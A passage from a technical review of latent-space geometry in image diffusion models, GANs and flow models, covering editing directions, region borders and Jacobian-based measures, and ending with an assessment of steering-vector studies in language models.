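 v_p = (I − V_out V_outᵀ)v,

 and rescale v_p to length 1.
5. Set x_t′ = x_t + λv_p and remove the remaining noise with DDIM.

An invented example with two latent coordinates shows what the projection in step 4 does. Suppose the mouth changes at rates of 2 and 1 along the two coordinates, and the rest of the face at rates of 0 and 3. The direction v that changes the mouth most is (0.89, 0.45), and a step of length 1 along it changes the mouth by 2.24 and the rest of the face by 1.34. Removing the part of v that lies along (0, 1) and rescaling to length 1 gives (1, 0), which changes the mouth by 2 and leaves the rest of the face unchanged. The projection reduces the change to the mouth only slightly here, but the reduction would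 be large if the mouth depended mainly on the second coordinate.

LOCO Edit applies the mask to the predicted image, and the edit direction v_p can have nonzero values anywhere in the noisy image. In Stable Diffusion, the method decodes the predicted latent grid into pixels before applying the mask, while the edit step changes the noisy latent grid. LOCO Edit can therefore account for changes that spread beyond the marked cells during decoding.

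Without a prompt, a person still has to look at the five candidates and decide what each does. A text-based version subtracts the image predicted with the prompt "portrait of a man" from the one predicted with "portrait of a man with glasses". The direction is Jᵀd, where d is this difference inside the mask and J is the Jacobian of the prediction made with the editing prompt. A small step along Jᵀd increases the prediction's agreement with d more than any other step of the same length. The same projection is then applied to this direction. This version can add glasses or curls, which the unsupervised search doesn't easily find.

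### Is the prediction really low-rank and linear?

Storing the whole Jacobian would be impractical, so LOCO Edit approximates its leading singular vectors by repeated multiplication. This is useful only if a small number of directions account for most of the change. Chen and colleagues define the rank of the Jacobian as the smallest r for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_r²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) > 0.99²,

where d is the number of values in the picture. They averaged r over 15 random starting noises in each of several models, including a U-Net trained on small photographs, transformers trained on faces and on ImageNet, and DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model. The ratio r/d was below 0.1 for noise levels from 0.2 to 0.7 and rose to nearly 1 at both ends. The rise near the clean end is easy to explain: with almost no noise to remove, the network returns its input, so every change in the input survives.

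Even with a ratio below 0.1, the rank could exceed 1,000 for a 64-by-64 colour image, which has 12,288 values. Edits could therefore still leak along directions other than the five removed in step 4. However, sample edits were more local with the projection than without it, and Chen and colleagues judged that five directions were enough for good results.

At a noise level of about 0.7, f_t was close to linear along a direction Δx of length 1. The output f_t(x_t + λΔx) had nearly the same length and direction as the straight-line prediction f_t(x_t) + λJΔx even at λ = 40, well beyond the range of −15 to 15 used for most edits. The error was much larger at noise levels near zero.

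This test is easier to pass than it looks, because both vectors include the unchanged picture f_t(x_t). Suppose that this picture has length 100, and that the predicted and actual changes each have length 5 but are at right angles to the picture and to each other. The predicted change is then completely wrong, yet adding each change to the picture gives two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.998. Comparing the changes alone would be a stricter test. The test also leaves out the later denoising steps, which affect the finished picture. Sample edits do grow stronger with λ and reverse when λ is negative.

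Chen and colleagues explain the results with an idealised set of images that lie in several low-dimensional flat subspaces at right angles to one another. With a single subspace, the best prediction is √α_t · MMᵀx_t, where the columns of M span the subspace. This is exactly linear and discards every part of x_t outside the subspace. With several subspaces, the prediction is a weighted average of such projections, with weights that depend on x_t. The bound on the error of the linear approximation then grows with the step size and with α_t/(1 − α_t), which is 9 when α_t is 0.9 but only 0.11 when α_t is 0.1. This agrees with the finding that the prediction is closer to linear at high noise, where α_t is small.

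The theory implies low rank at every noise level, but the measured rank was high near pure noise. It also doesn't explain why one singular vector should open the eyes and another change their colour. As the noise increases in the idealised model, all nonzero singular values become equal, and any rotation of the singular vectors within the space they span would then be equally valid. The theorem supports the claim that edited images stay plausible, but it doesn't show that each direction has a separate meaning.

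### The comparison with other methods

Chen and colleagues compared LOCO Edit with four published methods on CelebA-HQ, the celebrity portraits also used to train PGGAN. The four included Pullback, by Park and colleagues; NoiseCLR, which learns directions from 100 unlabeled images; and Blended Diffusion, which confines changes to a mask and guides them with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. For each method, people judged edits along 15 directions on 15 images. They counted an edit as local if it changed only one major feature, such as the eyes, nose or hair.

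| Method | Local edits judged successful | Overall difference from original (LPIPS) | Time to find a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO Edit | 0.80 | 0.08 | 79 seconds |
| Blended Diffusion | 0.55 | 0.03 | 120 seconds |
| Asyrp | 0.47 | 0.22 | 475 seconds |
| NoiseCLR | 0.32 | 0.14 | 1 day |
| Pullback | 0.32 | 0.16 | 8 seconds |

Blended Diffusion is the fairest comparison for LOCO Edit because it is the only other method in the table that uses a mask. Its better LPIPS score may not be an advantage, since an edit that changes nothing gets a perfect score, and Blended Diffusion failed to make the requested change in several samples. LOCO Edit had a local success rate of 0.80 against 0.55 for Blended Diffusion, a difference of about four of the 15 images. This favours LOCO Edit, but the sample is too small to say by how much.

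### Separating what regions share

Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*, combine masks with h-space. They divide a picture into regions, and for each region i compute the Jacobian J⁽ⁱ⁾ of the estimated noise there with respect to h_t. They then split it into two parts,

J⁽ⁱ⁾ ≈ C⁽ⁱ⁾ + A⁽ⁱ⁾.

The joint parts C⁽ⁱ⁾ of all regions respond to the same set of directions in h-space, such as one that changes gender and so alters the whole face. Each region's individual part A⁽ⁱ⁾ responds only to directions orthogonal to that set. An algorithm estimates the joint and individual parts in turn until both converge. Kouzelis and colleagues keep 30 joint directions and five individual ones per region, compute them at a noise level of 0.6, and add the chosen direction to h_t throughout denoising.

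LOCO Edit removes the directions that most change the area outside one mask, whether or not they also affect the inside. Joint and individual component analysis removes what the regions have in common. The individual directions it finds for two regions don't have to be at right angles, so an "eye" direction may still affect the mouth.

Kouzelis and colleagues measured leakage as the size of the pixel change outside the region divided by its size inside, averaged over 5,000 CelebA-HQ photographs. A lower value means the edit is more local. They compared their method with Asyrp, with the unmasked h-space directions of Haas and colleagues, and with a version that uses the mask but doesn't separate the joint part.

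| Method | Close eyes | Smile | Red lips | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asyrp | 3.95 | 4.32 | 3.75 | 6.04 |
| Unmasked directions | 5.18 | 4.30 | 6.61 | 4.05 |
| Mask only | 3.66 | 3.62 | 4.32 | 3.53 |
| Mask, joint part removed | 2.87 | 2.73 | 3.26 | 3.07 |

Removing the joint part improved all four edits, but the change outside the region was still about three times as large as the change inside. Measured by the usual Euclidean norm, a ratio of 3 means that only 10% of the squared pixel change is inside the region. A change spread evenly over the picture would give a ratio of 4.9 if the region fills 4% of the picture and 3.0 if it fills 10%. The edits leaked less than those made with the other methods, but these figures do not establish that they are local in absolute terms.

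Kouzelis and colleagues also used the same editing strength, 50, for every method instead of matching the size of the intended change. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with joint and individual component analysis, so it is unclear which of the two leaks less.

### Does a direction carry over to other images?

Both methods compute a direction from one image, one set of masks and one noise level, but Chen and colleagues claim that the direction works on any image from the same distribution. If it didn't, a user would need a new search for every photograph, and the direction would describe the original image more than the model. The researchers applied each of the 15 directions to three other portraits, forwards and backwards, which gave 90 cases for each method.

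Judges accepted 91% of the transfers for LOCO Edit, 66% for NoiseCLR, 58% for Asyrp and 14% for Pullback. They had to decide whether the edits of the two portraits changed the same features. An edit that changed the eyes and hair in both portraits could therefore pass, although it would fail the locality test. This may be why LOCO Edit scored higher on transfer than on the original local edits.

Directions also transfer easily between the portraits because every face is near the centre and the eyes are always in nearly the same place. When Chen and colleagues displayed the directions as pictures, those for eyes and lips had the shapes of eyes and lips. Such a direction acts partly like a stencil at a fixed position. In sample pictures, it still worked when the feature's position and shape changed moderately, and on faces from another dataset. It did almost nothing on images without the matching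 feature.

Kouzelis and colleagues tested many more images. They took all their directions from a single portrait, so the leakage figures for the 5,000 photographs also test whether the directions transfer to other images. But these photographs belong to the same aligned collection, and neither study reports a control with random directions of equal length.

In the idealised model of Chen and colleagues, transfer should work at high noise. The weights of the subspaces become equal there and the Jacobian no longer depends on the image, so every image has the same useful directions. At lower noise the weights differ between images, which agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that the directions of different images become less similar during denoising. The evidence supports reusing directions among aligned pictures of one kind at middle noise levels, but not across a collection like ImageNet,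 where objects vary in kind, size and position.

### Transformers and flow models

Diffusion transformers process the image as a set of patches and have no U-Net bottleneck, so methods based on h-space do not carry over directly. Zeng and colleagues leave the search for an equivalent to future work. LOCO Edit uses only a predicted clean image and its Jacobian. Chen and colleagues found the conditions it relies on, low rank and approximate linearity, in transformers and in a flow model, which learns a velocity that carries noise towards an image. In March 2026 they still listed direct editing in transformer and flow models as future work. Turri and colleagues changed a masked area in diffusion transformers by transplanting activations from a second picture, without using a direction for an attribute.

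Turan and colleagues look for coordinates in which the whole path of a flow model becomes linear, an idea from Koopman theory, which studies non-linear motion through functions that evolve linearly. A flow model generates an image by following dx/dt = v_t(x), with t running from noise at 0 to the image at 1. An encoder g turns each point on the path into 1,024 numbers z, and training adjusts g and a matrix L so that

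z_t = e^{tL} z₀.

A consistency term compares the linear motion with the original model's velocity at every stage, not just at the two ends. On 32 × 32 pixel images of faces, it reduced the average squared error along the path from 130 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.5 × 10⁻⁵. The linear equation fixes the coordinates only up to an invertible linear map, and the decoder trained with them determines which version is used.

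To edit an image, Turan and colleagues add a multiple of one of the matrix's modes to z and decode the result. For each attribute, they look for the mode that most consistently raises the image's CLIP score for it. To compute their coherence score, they assign each test image +1 if its CLIP score rises and −1 if it falls, then average these values.

| Attribute | With consistency term | Without it |
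|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Brown | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Smile | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Young | 0.45 | 0.32 |

A coherence score of 0.97 means that the glasses score rose in about 98% of images, and 0.52 means a rise in 76%. Each figure is the best among about 1,000 modes, so chance inflates all of them. The model without the consistency term is a useful control because it allows a similar choice of modes. Compared with this control, the modes for glasses and brown hair are convincing, but the smile mode is hardly better. The coherence score doesn't measure leakage, so even the glasses edit may change other parts of the face.

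Turan and colleagues also translated the glasses edit back into a change in the original model's starting noise. The translated edit produced clean pictures only when they had trained with the consistency term. The original model was a U-Net. The matrix L becomes too large to be practical for high-resolution pictures, and they propose applying the method to the compressed grids that modern diffusion transformers use.

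## Regions and the borders between them

Moving along a direction in the latent space of a GAN or diffusion model produces the intended edit only over a limited distance. One explanation is that a longer step leaves the region where the edit began. "Region" can mean a cell, which is a part of the latent space where the network is exactly linear; a part of the space that gives one kind of output, such as cats; or a cluster of dots in a two-dimensional picture of the space, which depends on how someone drew the picture. Only a cell has an exact definition that requires no judgement about the outputs, but a cell need not correspond to any recognisable kind of output.

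### Cells in which the network is linear

Many networks use a rule called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Take an invented decoder with the latent vector (a, b) and the output

max(0, a + b) + 2 max(0, a − b).

The lines a + b = 0 and a − b = 0 divide the plane into four cells. The output is 3a − b where a + b and a − b are both positive, a + b where only a + b is positive, 2a − 2b where only a − b is positive, and 0 elsewhere. The Jacobian is constant inside each cell, so it predicts the effect of a step exactly until the step leaves the cell. But the cells do not match kinds of output. For example, if outputs above 3 look like smiles, the border of the smiling region passes through three of the cells.

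In a large network, the cells are too small for this exactness to help with editing. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (Tiwari and Konidaris, 2022) cites a result by Hanin and Rolnick that, for inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1, the average distance to the nearest cell border is roughly one divided by the number of ReLU units. With 10,000 units, that is about 0.0001. Tiwari and Konidaris extended the theory to data on a manifold and found, using StyleGAN portraits, that the density of cell borders differs on and off the manifold of face images.

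Groups of neighbouring cells may still carry meaning. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, recorded which units were on or off for each input. When they grouped inputs to the language model GPT-2 by these patterns, they found groups with a shared meaning, such as terms for patients in medical trials. In an image classifier, cell borders were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. An untrained network did not show this difference. But contrary to their expectations, when the researchers scaled activations up, the predicted class often changed in places with few cell borders.

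In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of border directly. They took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word, and recorded the activations A and B of the last token after the first layer. They then replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α and measured how much the final layer's activation changed. For dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the final activation barely changed at first, jumped once, and then barely changed again. Over the same interpolation, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign. A region of similar output therefore seems to be far larger than a cell.

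Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while untrained models changed almost evenly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) also reports separate regions, and proposes that later layers pull slightly altered activations back towards natural ones. Counting crossed cell borders is a poor substitute for measuring the output. *Flat oceans* (2026), which includes tests on images of digits, notes that many crossings need not change the output much.

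### Why borders must exist

A GAN's generator is continuous, so its output cannot jump as the latent vector moves. If the training pictures show cats and dogs with nothing in between, every path from a cat's latent vector to a dog's must still pass through pictures that are neither. The generator can make this part of the path very short only if its output changes very quickly there.

The simplest case has one latent number z, drawn from a standard Gaussian, and one output number x. Half of the outputs should form a peak around −1 and half a peak around 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. An exact map sends each z to the x that has the same share of values below it. Its slope is the density of z divided by the density of x:

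slope = φ(z) / p(x).

Three quarters of the outputs lie below x = 1, the centre of the right-hand peak, so z is 0.674 there and the slope is 0.318/0.798, or about 0.40. Halfway between the peaks, z and x are both 0 and the slope is 0.399/0.000535, or about 745.

| z | Output x | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 745 |
| 0.0017 | 0.25 | 45 |
| 0.0285 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.674 | 1 | 0.40 |

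Latent values within 0.0285 of zero come up only 2.3% of the time, yet they produce all the outputs between −0.5 and 0.5. A latent step of 0.01 changes the output by 0.004 if it starts at the centre of the peak and by 0.40 if it starts at the border. Extrapolating from the Jacobian at the border gives a change of 7.45 for the same step, which is far too large because the slope is that steep only over a tiny distance.

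A different map could not avoid the steep slope. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved that any map from a Gaussian to two equal Gaussian peaks, a distance D apart and with standard deviation σ, has a maximum slope of at least

σ exp(D²/8σ²).

In the example, the bound is 0.25e⁸, or about 745. Adding latent coordinates does not lower it. Moving the peaks to −2 and 2 raises it to about 2 × 10¹³. If the gap contains no data, no finite slope is enough, so the model must either produce some outputs in the gap or leave out one of the groups.

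Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on data with peaks at −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, for which the bound is about 5 × 10²¹. The VAE produced many outputs between the peaks. The GAN reached steeper slopes and produced few, but it missed parts of the peaks. The diffusion model had neither problem, although its network had a relatively small maximum slope. A diffusion model applies its network many times, and the slopes multiply. For example, 50 steps that each stretch distances by 14% stretch them about 700-fold. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) found that diffusion models can still produce outputs between neighbouring peaks that are absent from the training data, but produce far fewer when one peak is moved further away.

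This argument requires borders only between separate groups, and Salmona and colleagues say it is an open question whether natural images form such groups. They suggest that GANs do well on celebrity portraits because these do not fall into well-separated groups. That would also help explain why a face model can change age or hair colour gradually, while a change from a cat to a dog may have to cross a border.

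### How GANs divide their latent space

Since latent vectors near a border give poor outputs, a good generator should have as little border as possible in the places it samples most. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, turned this into a bound on precision, the share of generated outputs that resemble real data:

precision ≤ 1 − (probability of a strip along the borders).

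The width of the strip is the smallest distance between two groups of data, divided by the generator's maximum slope, so a steeper generator loses fewer outputs.

When all groups are equally common and their number is at most one more than the number of latent dimensions, mathematicians know which division has the least border. Each group has one point, the points are spaced equally far from each other around the centre of the space, and each latent vector belongs to the group with the nearest point. With two groups, the border is a flat cut through the centre. With three groups in a plane, the regions are equal pie slices. All the regions are convex, so a straight line between two latent vectors in the same group stays in that group. Lengthening or shortening a latent vector never changes its group.

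Issenhuth and colleagues proved that if the groups are roughly equally far apart, a sufficiently steep generator with this division can come as close as we like to the best possible precision. When they trained a GAN on three groups almost in a row, its latent space had two parallel borders instead. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best division, so they tested several GANs. They labelled generated pictures with a classifier, then checked whether a linear rule could predict the label from the latent vector and whether straight lines between two vectors of one class stayed in that class.

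| Training pictures | Classes | Latent dimensions | Linear rule correct | Lines stay in class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 64 | 90.4% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional GAN | 10 | 64 | 65.3% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, transformer GAN | 10 | 256 | 70.7% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional GAN | 100 | 64 | 30.5% | 42.1% |

The digit model comes close to the ideal. The CIFAR-100 model does not, but the theorem does not cover a model with 100 classes in 64 dimensions. Its classifier was also right on only 61.8% of real test images, so some of the apparent border crossings may be labelling errors. Across CIFAR-10 generators of five different widths, precision and the linear rule's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98.

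Issenhuth and colleagues also trained a transformer GAN on CIFAR-10 without latent vectors near the borders of the ideal division. This slightly improved the pictures, raising precision from 72.8% to 74.9%, but slightly reduced their variety. Recall, the share of real images that the model can approximate, fell from 62.6% to 59.2%.

### Slices through Stable Diffusion

The noise space of a diffusion model is too large to map, so Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, examined flat slices. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDIM, drew three random noise vectors and combined them as

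z = z₀ + α(z₁ − z₀) + β(z₂ − z₀),

with α and β between 0 and 1. They rescaled each z to the length typical of Gaussian noise. For each of three such triplets they generated 60,000 pictures, always with the prompt "High quality picture, 4k, detailed".

To find borders, they estimated the Fisher metric, which measures how quickly the distribution of outputs changes with the latent position t:

g(t) = E[∇ log p(x|t) ∇ log p(x|t)ᵀ].

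DDIM produces a single picture for each noise vector, not a distribution, so Lobashev and colleagues treated each picture's CLIP features as the centre of an isotropic Gaussian. Under that assumption, g is the pullback metric JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the CLIP features with respect to α and β. They estimated g by training a small network to fit a function of α and β whose second derivatives give the metric.

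In the slices, Lobashev and colleagues found areas where the metric varied little, which they call phases. The metric changed abruptly between phases. Shortest paths were nearly straight inside a phase and bent at its borders. In one place, a tiny change in the noise switched the picture between a mountain and a lion. Enlarging this border revealed more interwoven patches of mountains and lions, from steps of 10⁻⁵ down to the limit of 16-bit precision. The researchers call the border fractal, but 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so rounding may account for some of the finest structure.

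The borders also depend on how we compare pictures. When Lobashev and colleagues replaced CLIP with a network that predicted α and β from the pixels, the result was smooth, because the network could tell all the pictures apart. With CLIP, adding a little noise during generation blurred the borders. The bent paths had little practical benefit. They averaged 72.3 in length in CLIP features, against 73.6 for straight lines, a difference well within the variation between paths.

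A slice has two dimensions, while this model's noise has 16,384, so most of the space remains unseen. Two patches of lions that look separate in a slice may join outside it, and a shorter path between two pictures may leave the slice. The prompt named no subject, so the model could generate either mountains or lions. A prompt for a portrait might produce fewer or different borders. The estimate is least reliable at the borders, because the theory behind it requires a smooth metric. The slices are good evidence that sharp borders exist in this model, but they can't show how common such borders are or how far a typical noise vector is from one.

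### Crossing a border during denoising

A border in the starting noise shows where two pictures diverge, but not when they do so during denoising. *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (Sakamoto and Sakamoto, 2026) locates this split in the denoising process. At low noise, a denoising step moves a noisy image roughly towards the nearest data point. A projection caustic is the set of positions where two or more data points are tied for nearest, which leaves the direction of the step undetermined.

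If S₁ and S₂ are the squared distances to two equally common data points and σ is the noise level, the first point's share of the pull is

w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp((S₁ − S₂)/2σ²)).

Suppose the data points are −1 and 1, so the caustic is at 0. At a noise level of 0.5, a noisy value of 0.1 is pulled 69% towards 1 and 31% towards −1. At a noise level of 0.1, the pull is almost entirely towards 1. The band in which each point has at least a tenth of the pull extends 0.27 to either side of the caustic at a noise level of 0.5, but only 0.011 at a noise level of 0.1. If one point is more common, the band shifts towards the rarer one.

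The data points of a real model are unknown, so Sakamoto and Sakamoto built a detector that measures how much the denoising direction turns when the noisy image changes slightly. In a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, they compared its signal with how much adding noise at different steps changed the final picture. The correlation averaged 0.93 over five runs.

A second test used the detector to decide when to intervene. Classifier guidance, which pushes a picture towards a chosen class during denoising, turned all 25 test pictures into airplanes when it acted at all 250 steps. When it acted only in the detected band, for about ten steps, it still turned 24 or 25 of them into airplanes. In a noisier band of similar length, it produced one airplane, the same as no guidance. Timing clearly matters, but with only one comparison band it is unclear whether using the detector is better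 than just intervening late.

The results were weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The average correlation over 30 runs had the predicted sign, but its magnitude was only 0.47 for pixel differences and 0.23 for LPIPS. For a prompt combining a mountain and a lion, the LPIPS correlation had the wrong sign. Sakamoto and Sakamoto also switched prompts partway through generation. Starting with a golden retriever and switching to a volcano gave a retriever with lava-like elements, and the opposite order gave a volcano with dog-like features. A late prompt can therefore add to a picture without replacing its main subject, at least in this pair.

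### Scaling, rank and complexity around a point

Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2025), in *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, asked whether the geometry around a single latent vector predicts what its picture will be like. They used three measures. If σᵢ are the nonzero singular values (stretching factors) of the Jacobian, then

local scaling = Σ log σᵢ

local rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ.

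Local scaling measures, on a log scale, how much the decoder expands a small volume. In the two-peak example, it is log 745 = 6.6 at the border and log 0.40 = −0.9 at the centre of a peak. Local rank is the effective number of directions in which the output can change, which is 2 for two equal singular values and about 1.4 if one is nine times the other. Local complexity measures roughness by counting the linear cells that intersect a small neighbourhood. Stable Diffusion uses smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so its cells are only approximate.

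They mostly tested the decoder that turns Stable Diffusion's compressed grid into a picture, not the denoising network. In a slice through the grids of a cat, a dog and a fox, local scaling and complexity were higher inside the triangle between the three than outside it, and rank was lower. Pictures from inside the triangle were recognisable, though some had visual errors. Further out, the pictures broke down even though local scaling was lower, so low scaling alone doesn't show that a location will produce a good picture.

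Humayun and colleagues also sorted 50,000 generated images into groups by local scaling. Variety within each group rose with scaling and then fell in the highest groups. A model's estimate of human preference also rose slightly and then fell, especially when the prompt had a weaker influence. In a separate comparison, 100 prompts for which Stable Diffusion reproduces training images had lower average scaling during denoising than 100 ordinary captions. These are differences between averages, so they do not show how reliably the measures would identify a single poor or memorised image. The two sets of prompts may also differ in subject.

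Humayun and colleagues provided better evidence that local scaling matters by intervening on it. They trained a network to estimate local scaling and used that network to guide generation. Raising the scaling added texture and background detail and increased variety, while lowering it blurred the background. These effects spread over the whole picture, so local scaling is more useful as a warning or a general control than as a way to edit one attribute.

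### How far a prediction holds

The two-peak example also shows how suddenly an edit can fail. The edit starts at the centre of the right-hand peak, where z is 0.674 and the output is 1, and moves towards the border. The slope at the starting point predicts that the output will fall by 0.40 for each unit moved in z.

| Step in z | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
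| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | −0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | −0.84 |

The first two steps stay in the region, and the prediction is nearly right for the shorter one. The third is only 0.2 longer than the second but ends in the other region. This jump cannot be predicted from the Jacobian at the starting point. Moving the same distances away from the border would cause no jump, so a safe step size depends on both the starting point and the direction.

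A user can look for a border by decoding several points along the path and adding more wherever two neighbouring pictures differ sharply. If the path stays inside one region, small steps have small and fairly predictable effects, although they can still change more than the intended attribute. Effects measured at the starting point no longer reliably predict what happens beyond a border. Near an interwoven border, like the one between the mountains and the lions, a change in the fifth decimal place can even produce a different kind of picture.

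## Straight and curved paths through a language model's activations

Steering a language model means changing its activations while it runs in order to change the text it writes. Most methods for choosing that change rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation h is approximately a sum of concepts:

h ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction for one concept, such as formality, and cᵢ is the amount of that concept in the current text. The directions of different concepts are nearly at right angles. If the hypothesis holds, adding a multiple of dᵢ changes that concept in proportion to the amount added, leaves the others unchanged, and works equally well on any text.

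### Steering with a difference of averages

To find a formality vector, a researcher runs the model on formal and informal prompts, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋).

To find a direction v for formality, a researcher averages a language model's activations at one layer over a set of formal prompts and subtracts the average over a set of informal ones. While the model writes, the researcher replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the edit. Averaging removes differences between individual prompts, such as their topics, but any other difference between the two sets stays in v. If the formal prompts are also longer, v will partly encode length. The same calculation gives a smile direction in an image model.

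*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tests how reliably such vectors work on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or behaviour. Each question has two answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. The researchers assigned the labels A and B at random so that v would not simply encode a letter. They computed v from the activations at the answer letter and added it back with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. For each multiplier, they measured the gap between the two letters' logits, which are the raw scores that the model converts to probabilities for the next token. The slope of this gap against the multiplier shows how strongly a question responds to steering.

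The slope varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. For several behaviours it was negative on almost half the questions, meaning that steering made the behaviour less likely. The answer format explained part of the variation, as some vectors worked better when the desired answer was A and others when it was B, although the training questions contained both equally often. The vectors also tended to work less well when the prompt included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

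An average can hide such failures. Suppose, for example, that the behaviour corresponds to a shift of (1, 0) in three quarters of the questions and (−1, 0) in the rest. The average is (0.5, 0), so steering with it works on most questions but pushes the activations the wrong way on a quarter of them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the models Tan and colleagues used. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when v separated the two groups well. A researcher can check both conditions from the training examples before steering.

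Writing a good paragraph about a chosen concept is much harder than choosing between two letters. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this task with 500 concepts and two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

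| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (small trained changes to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The harmonic mean is zero if any rating is zero and at least 1 otherwise, so an average of 0.239 means that at least three quarters of the responses scored zero on at least one of the three criteria. The researchers had already chosen the best strength for each concept using a separate set of instructions. Increasing the strength made the responses follow the instructions less well, so often no setting produced both the concept and a useful answer.

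The probe's direction and the difference of averages detect concepts equally well, but the probe's direction steers less than half as well. This result, on 500 concepts, again shows that a successful probe need not give a successful intervention. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference of averages scored 0.24 on both. Prompting is therefore the better starting point for a user who only wants the concept to appear. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) disputes the benchmark's low scores for directions from sparse autoencoders, but its best reported result is close to LoRA's, which is still below prompting's.

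### Can different vectors have the same effect?

Even a vector that steers well may not be the direction that the model itself uses for the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the outputs cannot identify that direction. For a small step, adding αv to an activation changes the logits by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

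J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

and v + n steers exactly as v does. The vectors n with this property form the null space of J. If the logits depended only on the first two of three coordinates, for example, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) would have the same effect despite an angle of 66 degrees between them.

The algebra is correct, but it matters in practice only if J has a large null space. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions and its vocabulary has many more tokens, so the logits could in principle respond to every dimension. Venkatesh and Kurapath ran 200 prompts and found that the activations varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 dimensions, depending on the layer. Qwen2.5 3B's activations varied appreciably in 116 to 139. They treat the remaining dimensions as the null space.

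This estimate has two problems. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 dimensions of variation in any model. Also, changing an activation along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still affect the later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are also the ones with little effect.

In their main experiment, they added a random vector at right angles to v and checked whether the text changed. They tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, using 100 test prompts and ten random vectors for each trait. A classifier scored the texts, and they measured the gap between average scores with Cohen's d, which divides the gap by the scores' spread. The average gap between steering with v and with v plus the random vector was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.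 Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.2 as negligible. Two independent groups of 100 texts would differ by about 0.11 on average by chance, so these gaps are close to what identical steering would give.

How surprising this is depends on the length of the added vector relative to v. The random vectors had length 1, while v was an average difference between activations, and the paper does not mention rescaling it. If v had length 10, adding a random vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees. The two steering vectors would then be almost the same, so similar texts would not be evidence of a null space. If both vectors had length 1, the addition would turn v by 45 degrees, and the test would be much more demanding.

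A second experiment avoids this problem by giving the random vector the same length as v. It compares logits instead of classifier scores:

| Trait | Llama: change from v | Llama: further change from added vector | Qwen: change from v | Qwen: further change from added vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 119 | 64 | 44 | 41 |
| Sentiment | 88 | 62 | 68 | 63 |
| Truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 113 | 118 |
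| Politeness | 117 | 99 | 53 | 53 |
| Agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 76 | 65 |

These vectors changed the logits by 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as steering did, whereas a vector in the null space would not change them further. Most of the vectors' effect was therefore visible in the outputs.

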